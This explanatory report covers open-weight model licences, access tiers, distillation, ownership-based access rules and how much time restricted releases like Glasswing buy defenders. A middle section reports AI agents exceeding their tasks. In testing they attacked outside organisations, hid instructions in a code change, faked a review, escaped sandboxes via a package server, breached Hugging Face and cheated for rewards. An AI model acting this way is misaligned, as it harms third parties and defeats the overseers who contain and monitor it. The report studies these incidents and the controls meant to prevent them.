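- In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit appeals court held that an ordinary contract between two parties creates a different kind of right from copyright, so courts can enforce it.
- In *Genius v. Google* (2022), the Second Circuit rejected a contract claim by a website that had transcribed song lyrics but didn't own them. The website was trying to control copying, which is the job of copyright law.
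- In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a California district judge blocked a social network from using its terms to control copies of public posts that belonged to its users.

Henderson and Lemley think bans on building competing models would fare worst under the last two decisions. Bans on harmful use would fare better, since a rule against impersonating people, for example, is more about privacy and deception than copying. Non-commercial terms fall in between.

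Computer-crime law is unlikely to help enforce such a licence. The Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that people with lawful access to a computer system don't break that law merely by using the system for a forbidden purpose. Someone who removes a safety filter from weights they were allowed to download hasn't broken into a computer system.

A developer that sued and won might not gain much either. Its losses are hard to quantify when a stranger uses its model for harassment, and an individual defendant may have no money. Many developers also have a reason not to sue, because they trained their models on websites whose terms forbid it. A ruling that made such terms easier to enforce could hurt them more than it helped.

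### Replies, and enforcement so far

Nobody can be sure that Henderson and Lemley are right until a court rules on the copyright status of weights, and Chae and colleagues still found no settled precedent in 2026. Henderson and Lemley's argument concerns American law, although they cite scholars who have raised similar doubts about Canadian and EU copyright. They concede that a narrow ban on a harmful use might be enforceable against someone who agreed to it directly, especially in the Seventh Circuit.

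Chae and colleagues want developers to replace standard open-source licences with licences that are written for open-weight models and include the usage policy. This would remove the conflict between Apache 2.0 and Alibaba's policy, and people would be more likely to see the rules. But a new licence wouldn't create copyright in weights if none exists, and they say weights are unlikely to qualify.

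McDuff and colleagues concentrate on detection. They suggest identifying models by their "fingerprints", marking model output so that others can trace it, and giving people a place to report violations. A developer could use the first two to prove that someone had its model, but it would still need evidence of a forbidden use.

The best argument for usage restrictions is that they can cover harms that legislation can't. The US constitution prevents the government from banning much hate speech and disinformation, but a private company may be able to ban them by contract. Henderson and Lemley accept this advantage but would rather have legislatures decide which uses to forbid, since companies write their terms without any public process and may enforce only those that protect their own business.

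Developers have rarely enforced their licences. In March 2023, Meta sent copyright takedown notices to websites that hosted unofficial copies of LLaMA, but it gave up once the copies had spread and recipients had begun to contest the notices. As of December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued anyone over its responsible-use terms, even though people were openly using image models to make sexual images of real people without their consent. The San Francisco City Attorney sued websites that offered to make such images, but under California's unfair competition law.

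Websites that host models can remove them quickly and without a court. Hugging Face removed models related to China's leader, Xi Jinping, in 2022 and 2023, and its staff publicly cited a section of the underlying project's licence. But it is unclear who asked for the removals, so the case is weak evidence of how Hugging Face treats ordinary breaches.

### One restriction, three steps

Suppose a company publishes a model whose licence forbids harassment and requires anyone who shares the model to pass the terms on. Google's licence for its Gemma models, quoted in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), similarly requires people to give "all third party recipients of Gemma or Model Derivatives a copy of this Agreement".

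1. A hobbyist downloads the model from the official page and accepts the terms. She fine-tunes it for casual conversation and uploads the result under Apache 2.0, without the original agreement. The restriction disappears here.
2. A start-up finds her version, sees the Apache label and builds a chat app with it. It puts its own code on GitHub under the MIT licence.
3. A customer uses the app to write hundreds of threatening messages to a former colleague.

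The company has a contract with the hobbyist and could sue her for leaving out the terms. But she didn't harass anyone, and the company would have trouble proving what loss her mistake caused. The company has no contract with the start-up or the customer. If the weights are protected by copyright, the start-up is infringing, even though it relied on the wrong label in good faith. If they aren't, the company probably has no claim against the start-up. The customer may have committed a crime, but that doesn't depend on the licence.

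### How often restrictions disappear

Relabelling of this kind seems to be common. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* studied about two million models on Hugging Face and found that licences tend to become less restrictive as people build new models from old ones. The paper suggests that developers feel the pressure to be open more strongly than they fear legal action.

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, followed licences from models to the applications that use them. They call the loss of terms along the way "license drift". The study had four main steps:

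1. They collected licence information for 1.6 million Hugging Face models, up to 22 April 2025, and selected 9,112 that had more than 20 likes.
2. They searched GitHub for Python files that named those models.
3. They analysed the code to check that it actually ran the model and didn't just mention it in a comment. This left 136,375 repositories, which used 6,999 different models.
4. They identified the licences in each repository and compared them with the model's licence, using a table of which licences are compatible.

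One study found a licence conflict in 128,568 of 362,424 links between a model and a repository, or 35.5%. In 84.9% of the conflicts, the model had a licence written for machine learning, usually one that forbids certain uses, and the repository had a permissive licence. Only 0.4% of repositories that used a model with a machine-learning licence kept a licence of that kind, compared with 25.3% for copyleft licences, which require people to share derived work on the same terms.

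The 35.5% depends heavily on how one reads the licences. The same links gave a rate of 3.2% with the European Commission's compatibility table and 1.1% with a table from an earlier study. Jewitt and colleagues argue that the older tables miss the special duties in AI licences. Their own table treats those licences as requiring every application to include the original terms. That reading is strict for a repository that contains only code that fetches the model from elsewhere, because its author can put an MIT licence on that code without claiming anything about the weights.

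The 0.4% figure is better evidence because it doesn't depend on deciding what counts as a violation. It suggests that someone who reads the licence in an application's repository will almost never learn about the restrictions on the model it uses. But it doesn't show how many people break those restrictions, since an application with the wrong licence may be a harmless translation tool.

Most of the licence conflicts seem to result from carelessness. Jewitt and colleagues calculated that developers could fix 86.4% of them by choosing a different licence for the application. Automatic warnings on GitHub or Hugging Face might therefore help honest developers considerably, although they wouldn't affect people who remove the terms on purpose.

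### Who pays attention to a licence

Companies with lawyers and assets have good reason to obey a licence that might not hold up in court, because even winning a lawsuit is expensive. Cooley tells companies considering an open-weight model that the licence is often the first legal issue to settle. It advises them to check whether they may use the model commercially, fine-tune it and pass it on, and to look into the licensing history of any model someone else has modified. A company that followed this advice might well have noticed the hobbyist's missing agreement.

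Such companies are also easy to find, because a business that sells access to Mistral Large 4 has to advertise, and Mistral can then ask whether it has an agreement. Meta's limit of 700 million users applied only to a handful of very large companies, all with legal departments. Licences are therefore much better at protecting a developer's commercial interests than at preventing misuse.

Researchers take licences seriously too, which can discourage useful work. Meta's terms for Llama 3.2 forbid people to intentionally "circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures", with no exception for research. The clause may deter careful academics from testing whether the safeguards can be removed, even though criminals can ignore it.

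Criminals working under false names, people making abusive images at home and foreign intelligence services risk almost nothing by breaking a licence, because they either never agree to the terms or don't expect anyone to enforce them. If these are the people a developer is worried about, it shouldn't publish a model with a ban on some dangerous use unless it would also be willing to publish the model without the ban.

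## What do access limits fail to stop?

Unlike a developer that publishes weights, a company that hosts its own model can close a rule-breaker's account. This helps only if the company can tell who is breaking the rules and a person is causing the harm. Some people use other people's accounts. AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, can do damage that their approved users never asked for. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into another company's systems.

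### Resold and shared accounts

A developer applies its rules to accounts, which works well when each account belongs to a person or organisation the developer knows. Resellers undermine this by opening an account and letting strangers send requests through it, often via a proxy, a server that forwards other people's traffic. Sharing a password has the same effect on a smaller scale.

When people use a model through a reseller, the developer's identity check identifies only the reseller, and a regional block may detect only the proxy's location. Monitoring also becomes less useful. Suppose 1,000 people share an account and each sends 100 requests a day. If 20 of one person's requests are harmful, they make up a fifth of that person's requests but only 0.02% of the account's. Closing the account also cuts off the other 999 people, and the reseller can move everyone to a new account.

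Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans most of these practices. Customers may not resell or proxy Claude without authorisation, including by running services that route requests through consumer subscriptions. They may not open several accounts to avoid detection. Anyone Anthropic has banned may not return through a new or existing account, and other customers may not give them access. Penalties range from a warning to loss of access.

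Rules like these let Anthropic close an account for resale without showing that any of the hidden users did harm, but it still has to discover the resale. This should be easier in the higher tiers of its Cyber Verification Program, where user caps and mandatory company accounts make many unrelated users easy to notice. It is harder with models on general sale, which have far more accounts. Resale of those models mostly helps people get around bans and regional limits, since the public doesn't have to pass a professional check to use them.

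### Copying a model through its answers

Someone with only hosted access to a model can still train another model on its answers, which is called distillation. They then have their own set of weights, which no access tier covers. The copy is usually a partial imitation, so the developer loses less than it would if the original weights leaked, but in both cases it can't take the weights back.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) give a safety reason for forbidding training on a model's outputs, which "can transfer capabilities without carrying those safeguards over". OpenAI also has an obvious commercial reason, because a good copy competes with the original. The commercial reason applies even when the copied ability is harmless.

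A developer can seldom identify a copier from a single request. A request for a worked solution to a maths problem could come from a student or from someone collecting training data. The developer therefore has to look at volume, but a copier can spread requests across accounts. If each account can make 1,000 requests a day, collecting 10 million answers would take one account more than 27 years. With 5,000 accounts, it would take two days, and none would exceed its limit. To detect this, the developer has to work out that the accounts belong together. It could also require proof of identity from everyone, which would make false accounts more expensive but would also burden honest customers.

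OpenAI's current rules, which took effect on 20 November 2026, cover more than copying answers. Customers may not use its models to write training tasks, score answers or select training data for a model meant as a substitute for OpenAI's. The ban also applies to people who do this work for someone else, and to outputs from ordinary use or testing that later end up in training. OpenAI's *We're updating our Usage Policies* (2026) describes these rules as a clarification of existing restrictions.

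OpenAI can't always tell from a company's requests whether the company will use the output in a way OpenAI forbids. Suppose a company uses an OpenAI model to grade the answers of a chatbot it is building. OpenAI allows it to use the grades for evaluation, such as deciding whether the chatbot is ready for sale, but not as rewards to train a general chatbot that competes with ChatGPT. The requests would be identical in both cases.

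The ban is also a contract term, so, like a model licence, it may not bind a laboratory that trains on OpenAI answers it finds online. It may be hard to enforce in an American court even against a customer, as Henderson and Lemley argue about bans on building competing models. OpenAI can close the account without going to court, but by then the copier may already have enough answers. It is therefore important to interrupt the copying as it happens, which Anthropic tries to do with a classifier on Fable 5 that diverts suspected distillation to a weaker model.

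### Prior approval for intermediaries

Many legitimate businesses also stand between a developer and its users. A model router sends each request to one of several companies' models, depending on price or quality. An AI gateway gives an organisation a single connection to many models. Either can hide the end user from the developer as thoroughly as a secret reseller does.

From 20 November, a business needs OpenAI's review and approval to let other people use OpenAI's models directly. An app doesn't need approval just because a model powers its own features. A tax program that has a model explain a form is exempt, but a website where customers choose an OpenAI model and send it any prompt needs approval. Many products fall in between, such as a writing app with an open-ended chat window, and the policy doesn't specify how much freedom a user must have before access counts as direct.

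According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026), approved intermediaries must apply protections that meet OpenAI's standards, investigate suspected misuse, address any concerns and enforce consistently across their services. OpenAI is in effect asking them to do the monitoring that it can't do itself when it sees only one customer.

This partly reverses an earlier decision. OpenAI used to review apps built on its models. According to the policy's change log, in October 2022 it stopped making developers wait for approval, and two weeks later it stopped requiring them to register their apps. It replaced these checks with automated and manual monitoring. The new rule restores prior approval only for businesses that pass users through to its models, where OpenAI's own monitoring reveals the least about individuals.

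OpenAI's approval rule should work best on established routers and gateways, which advertise openly and would lose their business without access. It does little to identify resellers who never apply, but once OpenAI finds one, the lack of approval is enough to justify closing the account. The policy sets out no criteria for approval, so an intermediary can't tell in advance whether its safeguards are good enough. The missing criteria are more of a concern because OpenAI competes with some of these businesses for customers.

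### Rules about who owns the customer

Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in some places, including China, and its regional rules address customers that hide their origin behind a subsidiary rather than a proxy. If the rules were based only on location, a business in an unsupported place could get access by setting up a subsidiary in a supported country and applying from that address.

In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* barred organisations controlled by unsupported jurisdictions, wherever they operate. The ban includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those jurisdictions. One of Anthropic's reasons was that such organisations could use distillation to advance their own AI development.

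The latest version took effect on 12 November 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reports that it excludes an organisation if any of these is in an unsupported region:

- the place where it is incorporated
- its headquarters
- the people or organisations that own a majority of it or control it

Anthropic calls this a clarification of its existing policy. Testing for control as well as ownership matters when companies own other companies. Suppose a parent company in an unsupported region owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 60% of a customer in Singapore. The parent's indirect stake in the customer is only 36% (60% of 60%), but it still controls the customer, because it can outvote the holding company's other shareholders and the holding company can outvote the customer's other shareholders.

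A rule that restricts access by ownership depends on accurate information about who owns each company. A large subsidiary usually appears in its parent's accounts, and its lawyers will probably tell it not to apply. A small company whose registered owner is a front man could pass a quick check, and someone who rents access from a reseller doesn't need a company. The rule therefore mainly stops businesses that are open about their ownership, including some that had no plan to copy Claude.

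### Honest users and agents that stray

Harm can also arise inside an approved tier. The security duties that developers attach to their tiers offer some protection against stolen accounts, but developers have no equally established remedy for an agent that exceeds its task while working for the approved user.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models with fewer safeguards, is about as trustworthy a user as a developer could find. In July 2026 it reviewed 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge, carried out with several models. In 10 of them (about 8%), an agent had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* quotes an AISI statement that there were 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious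 case, an agent tried to put malicious code into an open-source project.

In one attempt Willison describes, the agent proposed a change to the project that contained hidden instructions, and a second agent then pretended to have reviewed the code. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that AISI said it knew of no real-world harm.

AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, so Willison found the result "entirely unsurprising", which is a fair criticism of the test's design. But a security firm in a top access tier may also want an agent with internet access and few filters, because its clients' systems are on the internet. The split of 17 to two doesn't show that Mythos 5 strays more readily, because the models may not have had equal shares of the 122 runs.

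Attempts like these are called supply-chain attacks because they tamper with something the target relies on, such as a software package, instead of attacking the target directly. Gooding, writing for the security company Socket in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, reports that GPT-6 Astra also attempted them during testing, and that independent tests found that it went beyond its scope and that monitoring had gaps. Such attacks should be far rarer in everyday use, because ordinary customers have the classifiers on and mostly give their agents tasks that don't involve hacking.

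### Why vetting the user doesn't help

Vetting reduces the number of malicious users, but these cases involved none. Suppose a programme has 1,000 members, all honest, who each give an agent 200 tasks a month. If the agent goes seriously out of bounds in one task out of 10,000, the programme will have about 20 incidents a month. A stricter identity check would reduce that number only by admitting fewer people.

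Approving a user for wider access can even increase the risk that an AI agent attacks something on its own. A classifier that blocks exploit code for a criminal also blocks it for such an agent, so a developer that switches the classifier off for a trusted user removes a check on the agent too. The user's good character can't replace that check, because the user may be asleep while the agent works.

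More useful controls limit what the agent can reach and do. The operator can confine it to an isolated network, give it credentials for only the systems under test, and require a person or a second model to approve risky actions. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives some evidence for controls of this kind. OpenAI measured how often a model attacked systems outside its task. In early experiments, the rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the software and standing instructions from Codex, OpenAI's coding product, instead of a bare research setup.

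This is a large effect for something as simple as better instructions and surrounding software, but it is OpenAI's own preliminary figure, from a test it designed after an embarrassing incident. Customers who build agents through the API may write different instructions and get a smaller benefit. Even a hundredfold reduction leaves some risk when use is heavy enough. If an agent strayed in 1 in 100 difficult tasks before the change and 1 in 10,000 after it, a million such tasks would still produce 100 incidents.

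### The break-in at Hugging Face

The incident behind that test happened during ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI ran the evaluation internally in sandboxes (isolated computer environments meant to keep agents off the internet) and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

Two models took part in the break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards and a research model of similar size that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The research model did most of the damage. OpenAI did not intend to release it, and only a small number of staff used it, so it was fully closed on Solaiman's gradient.

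Some of the tasks may have been impossible, since no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 in OpenAI's own tests. Agents that couldn't solve a task kept looking for other ways to succeed, and found they could leave messages for one another on a server meant for downloading software packages. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the server.

OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face:

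| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left notes for one another on the package server; by 26 May, used a flaw in it to reach the internet | An internal team saw some of the messages and the forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator control of the server and scanned the research network | An alert led staff to the evaluation, but the on-call team advised that it could continue |
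| 4–7 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and made repairs, then resumed the tests |
| 8–13 July | Found a new flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the break-in at the time |
| 19–20 July | Took control of other parts of OpenAI's research systems | An alert led to an investigation, which connected the agents to Hugging Face |

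The agents got into Hugging Face by combining login credentials that users had left exposed online with flaws in the site's systems. They ran their own code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from a single server to administrator access across several groups of machines. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. A day later, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

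OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions. It found that similar cheating had earned rewards during training, which made the behaviour more likely to recur. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a hidden software library. It found a way into where the library was stored, copied the answer and got the reward.

OpenAI also asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident, and their report concentrates on how the agents worked together. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, so the independent review excluded the missed warnings of May and June. OpenAI describes those warnings in its own report, from which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed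 some signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI itself says some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

OpenAI's models have attacked outsiders during tests, and so did Mythos 5 at AISI. But AISI had given Mythos 5 internet access, so it didn't have to break out of a sandbox first.

Access limits could not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because they control who may use a model, and the users here were OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI says its production safeguards would have flagged the activity, but it had turned them off on purpose for the test. Developers need such tests to learn how dangerous a model is and how tightly to restrict it, so they have to contain the model properly while running them. OpenAI plans to use several independent barriers, so that a single flaw no longer lets a model escape, and to monitor the models' written reasoning for signs of trouble.

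### Staged access inside a company

A developer can also stage access among its own staff, widening or narrowing what employees and the jobs they run may do with a model, as it would for customers. On 20 July OpenAI disclosed that it had restricted internal use of a long-horizon model, one built to work on a task for a long time, and had later restored access.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had by 23 July reported shutting down all jobs that used the research model's family, and it had locked away the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model responsible and any models derived from it. It decided to allow models back one job at a time, with conditions on the network each job can reach, the instructions it uses, and who monitors and reviews it. For example, an engineer might be allowed to run a model on a closed set of programming problems but not on a cybersecurity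 test.

These conditions address the cause of the harm better than most public tiers do, because they apply to what an agent can access as well as to the person who starts it. OpenAI could also limit how long an agent works. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the message board, and some had budgets far larger than any OpenAI sells.

A company may not fully control even its own models. On 29 July, six days after the reported shutdown, OpenAI found and shut down another saved version from the same family. Outsiders also know less about internal stages than public ones. Customers notice when a company withdraws a product, but nobody outside the company would notice if it restored access to an internal model too early.

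### Sorting the risks

Access limits work best when the harm depends on a particular person who cannot easily get the same access elsewhere. They become less effective as that person gains money, accomplices or extra accounts, and they have no direct effect when no user intended the harm. The table groups the risks by how well limiting who may use a model can address them. Limits on what the model itself may access are a separate protection.

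| Risk | Effect of limiting who has access | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger casually tries a restricted model for something harmful | Strong | The stranger has no account in the tier and would have to deceive or rob someone who does |
| A known offender keeps misusing one account | Strong | The host can close it |
| An organised group uses resellers or many false accounts | Weak | Each closure costs the group little |
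| A competitor distils a model on general sale | Weak | The requests can look ordinary, and the copier keeps the answers |
| A criminal takes over a verified account | Weak | Vetting describes the real owner; account security does most of the work |
| An approved professional decides to misuse the model | Weak | Past conduct is only a rough guide, though monitoring may catch the misuse |
| An agent exceeds an honest user's task | None | There is no malicious user to exclude |
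| A model causes harm during internal tests | None | The developer hasn't given outsiders access yet |

For the weak entries, the effect depends on how much delay or expense the limits add. A reseller's customers may pay more and lose their connection every few weeks, which will deter some of them but is unlikely to deter a government. Strict limits on a small tier can also protect a restricted model fairly well, but they don't restrict a similar model that another company sells to anyone.

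## How much time does a restricted stage buy?

Keeping a dangerous model from the public helps only while the people refused access can't get a comparable one elsewhere. In cybersecurity, defenders can use that time to find and fix flaws with the model before attackers get one that can find them too. The value of a restricted stage therefore depends on how long that time lasts and how fast defenders can fix the flaws.

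### The case for a head start

Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, compare restricted access to a quarantine, which gains time but does not cure anyone. In a May 2025 report, they introduced the term "differential access" for shaping who gets AI with advanced cyber abilities so that defenders gain on attackers. They proposed small coalitions between AI developers and "keystone defenders", companies and foundations whose software many others rely on. Their examples included Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, which all became Glasswing partners.

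The proposal relies on many organisations using the same software. When the maintainer of a widely used component fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the new version benefits, including organisations that never had access to the model. A few hundred well-placed defenders can therefore protect a very large number of users, but they can do much less for a hospital that has set up its own network badly.

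Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the time that restriction buys an "adaptation buffer". It starts when a new model's abilities become known and ends when bad actors can match them. She thinks restriction can only be temporary because, although training the best model of the day gets more expensive every year, matching any fixed level of ability gets rapidly cheaper. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a good gaming chip a couple of years later.

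If the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, inspectors would eventually have to watch everyone who owned a plot of land. Toner expects permanent limits on AI misuse to become similarly invasive, and to fail anyway. But she disagrees with the many open-source advocates who, she says, end the argument there. Because the dangerous ability will still spread, she thinks society needs some other protection before it does. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) made the same general point, calling adaptation "a crucial complement" to modifying what AI systems can do.

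Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the spread of an ability, for example by keeping new models private for some months. They can also forecast the ability earlier, so that people start preparing before any model has it. The preparations don't have to involve AI. For cyberattacks, she suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure and planning for recovery after a major attack. For biological threats, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and monitoring disease. She presents these as sketches because she isn't an expert in either field.

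A head start that nobody uses can leave people worse prepared than they think. Ee and Kraprayoon's example is China's "zero Covid" policy, which kept the virus under control for about two years after the first lockdowns. The country's vaccines were weaker than the Western mRNA ones, and too few old people took them. A wave of deaths followed when the policy ended.

### How far do open-weight models trail?

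The lag of open-weight models is the time from when a closed model first reaches some level of performance to when an open-weight model first matches it. Estimates differ by a factor of more than two. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, puts the average at about three months for the period up to October 2025 and about four months since January 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute found lags of four to seven months for two models on cyber tasks. In June 2026, Ee and Kraprayoon gave about eight months as the past trend.

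The figures differ partly because they measure different things. Epoch's index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, so an open-weight model can catch up on the index while still trailing badly at hacking, or the reverse. AISI's range is more relevant here, but two models are a small sample, and a model can match another on set tasks without matching it at finding unknown flaws in real software. None of these figures is a safe guide to the lag in biology, where the tests and training data are different.

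Mistral's Large 4 shows how hard it is to tell when the interval has ended. Mistral released the weights just under seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Large 4's high Cybench score doesn't establish whether it could find the vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview found in browsers and operating systems.

The lead also depends on who the attacker is. A government with its own AI laboratory may not need an open-weight model. A criminal group with money can rent the hardware for a large open-weight model as soon as the weights appear, while someone with one home computer has to wait for a smaller version. A rival company could end the lead sooner by selling a comparable model with poor safeguards. In June, Anthropic, an interested party, forecast that many rivals would have such models in 6 to 12 months.

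### What Glasswing found

By 22 May 2026, about six weeks after the announcement, Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Most partners had found hundreds each. Several told Anthropic they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical, and judged that there were fewer false alarms than with human testers.

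Anthropic's update doesn't give the total number of these flaws that the partners had repaired. The best individual case is Mozilla, which found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing the model. This is a favourable case because Mozilla controls its own code and employs people to repair it. The later survey figure of at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities also counts discoveries, so it can't show how much safer the partners' software had become.

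More is known about open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. By May it had used Mythos Preview on more than 1,000 projects. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, examined 1,752 of the 6,202. They confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real but rated only 1,094 (62.4%) high or critical. If the rest are similar, nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 are real flaws of high or critical severity.

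On a public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) tracks what happens to the open-source findings afterwards. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to a security mailing list, recorded the totals that the dashboard showed in May, which makes a comparison possible:

| Open-source findings, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
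| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |

Maintainers patched 532 more flaws in a little over five months, or about 100 a month. Over the same period, the number of possible flaws grew by nearly 15,000. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to fix everything already reported, even if Anthropic reported nothing new.

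All 629 of these flaws have patches, but Anthropic warns that this doesn't guarantee that people have widely installed them. A company that still runs an old version of a program remains exposed to the flaws in it.

### Why repairs lag behind discoveries

A model can produce a suspected flaw much faster than a person can check one. Reviewers have to reproduce the problem, judge how serious it is, see whether somebody has already fixed it, and write a report the maintainer can use. By November the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 findings, about one in six. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) quotes Anthropic's admission in October that it remained "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings."

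Anthropic has tried to get around the bottleneck by sending unreviewed findings to maintainers who ask for them. These made up 3,225 of the 5,087 reports by November. In October it also launched a service that lets maintainers request a scan and sort through the results themselves. Both get the information out sooner but leave the checking to maintainers, who are often volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 that were public by early November, he had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low in severity and not yet assessed the other nine.

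His results may be compatible with the dashboard, which lists 94.2% of findings as genuine. That percentage covers only findings that the outside firms reviewed, and Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that it includes duplicates and real bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. A maintainer who takes unreviewed reports should expect a lower share of useful ones, but one project isn't enough to show how much lower.

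Writing a patch takes time too. In May, Anthropic said a high- or critical-severity flaw took two weeks to patch on average. At that rate, a maintainer who handled ten such reports one after another would need 20 weeks. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Maintainers were also dealing with large numbers of poor AI-generated bug reports.

Each patch also needs testing. Ee and Kraprayoon cite the faulty CrowdStrike update that disrupted airports in 2024 as an example of a security company getting this testing wrong. Organisations that install a patch have to test it again on their own systems, and a hospital or water utility may be unable to switch those systems off whenever an update arrives.

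Repairs can go much faster when a company works on its own code, because it doesn't have to persuade a stranger to act. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a tool that scans code and suggests fixes, customers used it with the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. In August, Anthropic announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help to secure open-source software, with patching as one of the main purposes. Credits pay for use of the model, but volunteers with a queue of reports are short of other things too.

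### Critics of the repair record

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls the results "a staggering failure". VulnCheck, a security company, counted 217 fixes in Anthropic's ledger, a public list of individual findings, and only 15 of those were new since September. The dashboard reports 629 patches on the same date. The two totals evidently cover different things, and the reason for the gap is unclear. On either count, maintainers had fixed less than 2% of everything the models had flagged.

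That percentage is unfair to the maintainers, because most of the 37,966 findings are unchecked and some will turn out to be wrong. Maintainers also can't repair flaws that nobody has reported to them. The patched share of reported flaws is a fairer measure, and it rose from 6% in May to 12% in November.

VulnCheck also treats about 1,650 duplicates in the ledger as a sign that other people had found the flaws while Anthropic's reports were pending. But Anthropic's glossary defines a duplicate as an entry that matches another of Anthropic's own findings. The duplicates therefore show that the first count was too high, and they aren't evidence that anyone else had found the flaws independently.

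### A simple model of the head start

Suppose defenders know of N serious flaws, repair r of them a month, and have D months before attackers get a comparable model. The share they repair in time is r × D / N, capped at 100%. With 10,000 flaws, 1,000 repairs a month and a four-month lead, they repair 4,000 flaws, or 40%.

The 10,000 is roughly the number of serious flaws that Glasswing's partners had found by May, and four months is close to Epoch's recent estimate. The 1,000 repairs are an assumption. The open-source programme made about a tenth as many and Claude Security's customers made well over twice as many, though neither figure is limited to serious flaws. The table shows how the result changes.

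| Lead in months | Repairs a month | Share of 10,000 flaws repaired in time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,000 | 40% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 20% |
| 4 | 2,000 | 80% |
| 2 | 2,000 | 40% |
| 8 | 1,000 | 80% |
| 4 | 100 | 4% |

Doubling the rate of repair has the same effect as doubling the lead. A developer has limited influence over the lead, which depends on what competitors publish, but it can do more to speed up repairs by paying for reviewers or giving maintainers finished patches instead of bare reports. To repair all 10,000 flaws in four months, defenders would need to fix 2,500 a month.

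Once people are repairing flaws as fast as they can, finding more doesn't increase the number repaired. It may still help them choose which to repair first, since a maintainer with 50 confirmed flaws can start with the worst. If the first 40% of repairs fix the flaws that attackers would use most, they remove much more than 40% of the danger.

### What the model leaves out

Several omissions make the simple result too optimistic. Defenders keep learning of new flaws, because programmers write new code and better models find problems in the old code. If defenders learn of another 500 serious flaws each month, the total after four months is 12,000, and 4,000 repairs cover a third of them instead of 40%.

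The model also counts a flaw as repaired when the patch comes out, though users are safe only once they have installed it. If 70% of the affected systems have the patches when attackers catch up, the 40% falls to 28% on average. Attackers can also compare the old version of a program with the patched one to find the flaw, then attack people who haven't updated. For those people, a flaw with a published patch can be more dangerous than one nobody knows about. AI models make this comparison easier, so a faster supply of patches increases the pressure to install them quickly.

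Attackers may also need only one unrepaired flaw. Suppose a company depends on three programs that each have one serious flaw, and each flaw has an independent 40% chance of being repaired. The chance that all three are repaired is 6.4%. Other defences can still stop an intruder who exploits a remaining flaw, so Anthropic recommends measures that don't depend on any particular patch, such as multi-factor authentication and detailed logs.

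The work doesn't start at full speed, either. If defenders spend the first month checking findings and publish repairs only in the remaining three, the share drops to 30%. The lead can also end without warning. Toner worries that someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

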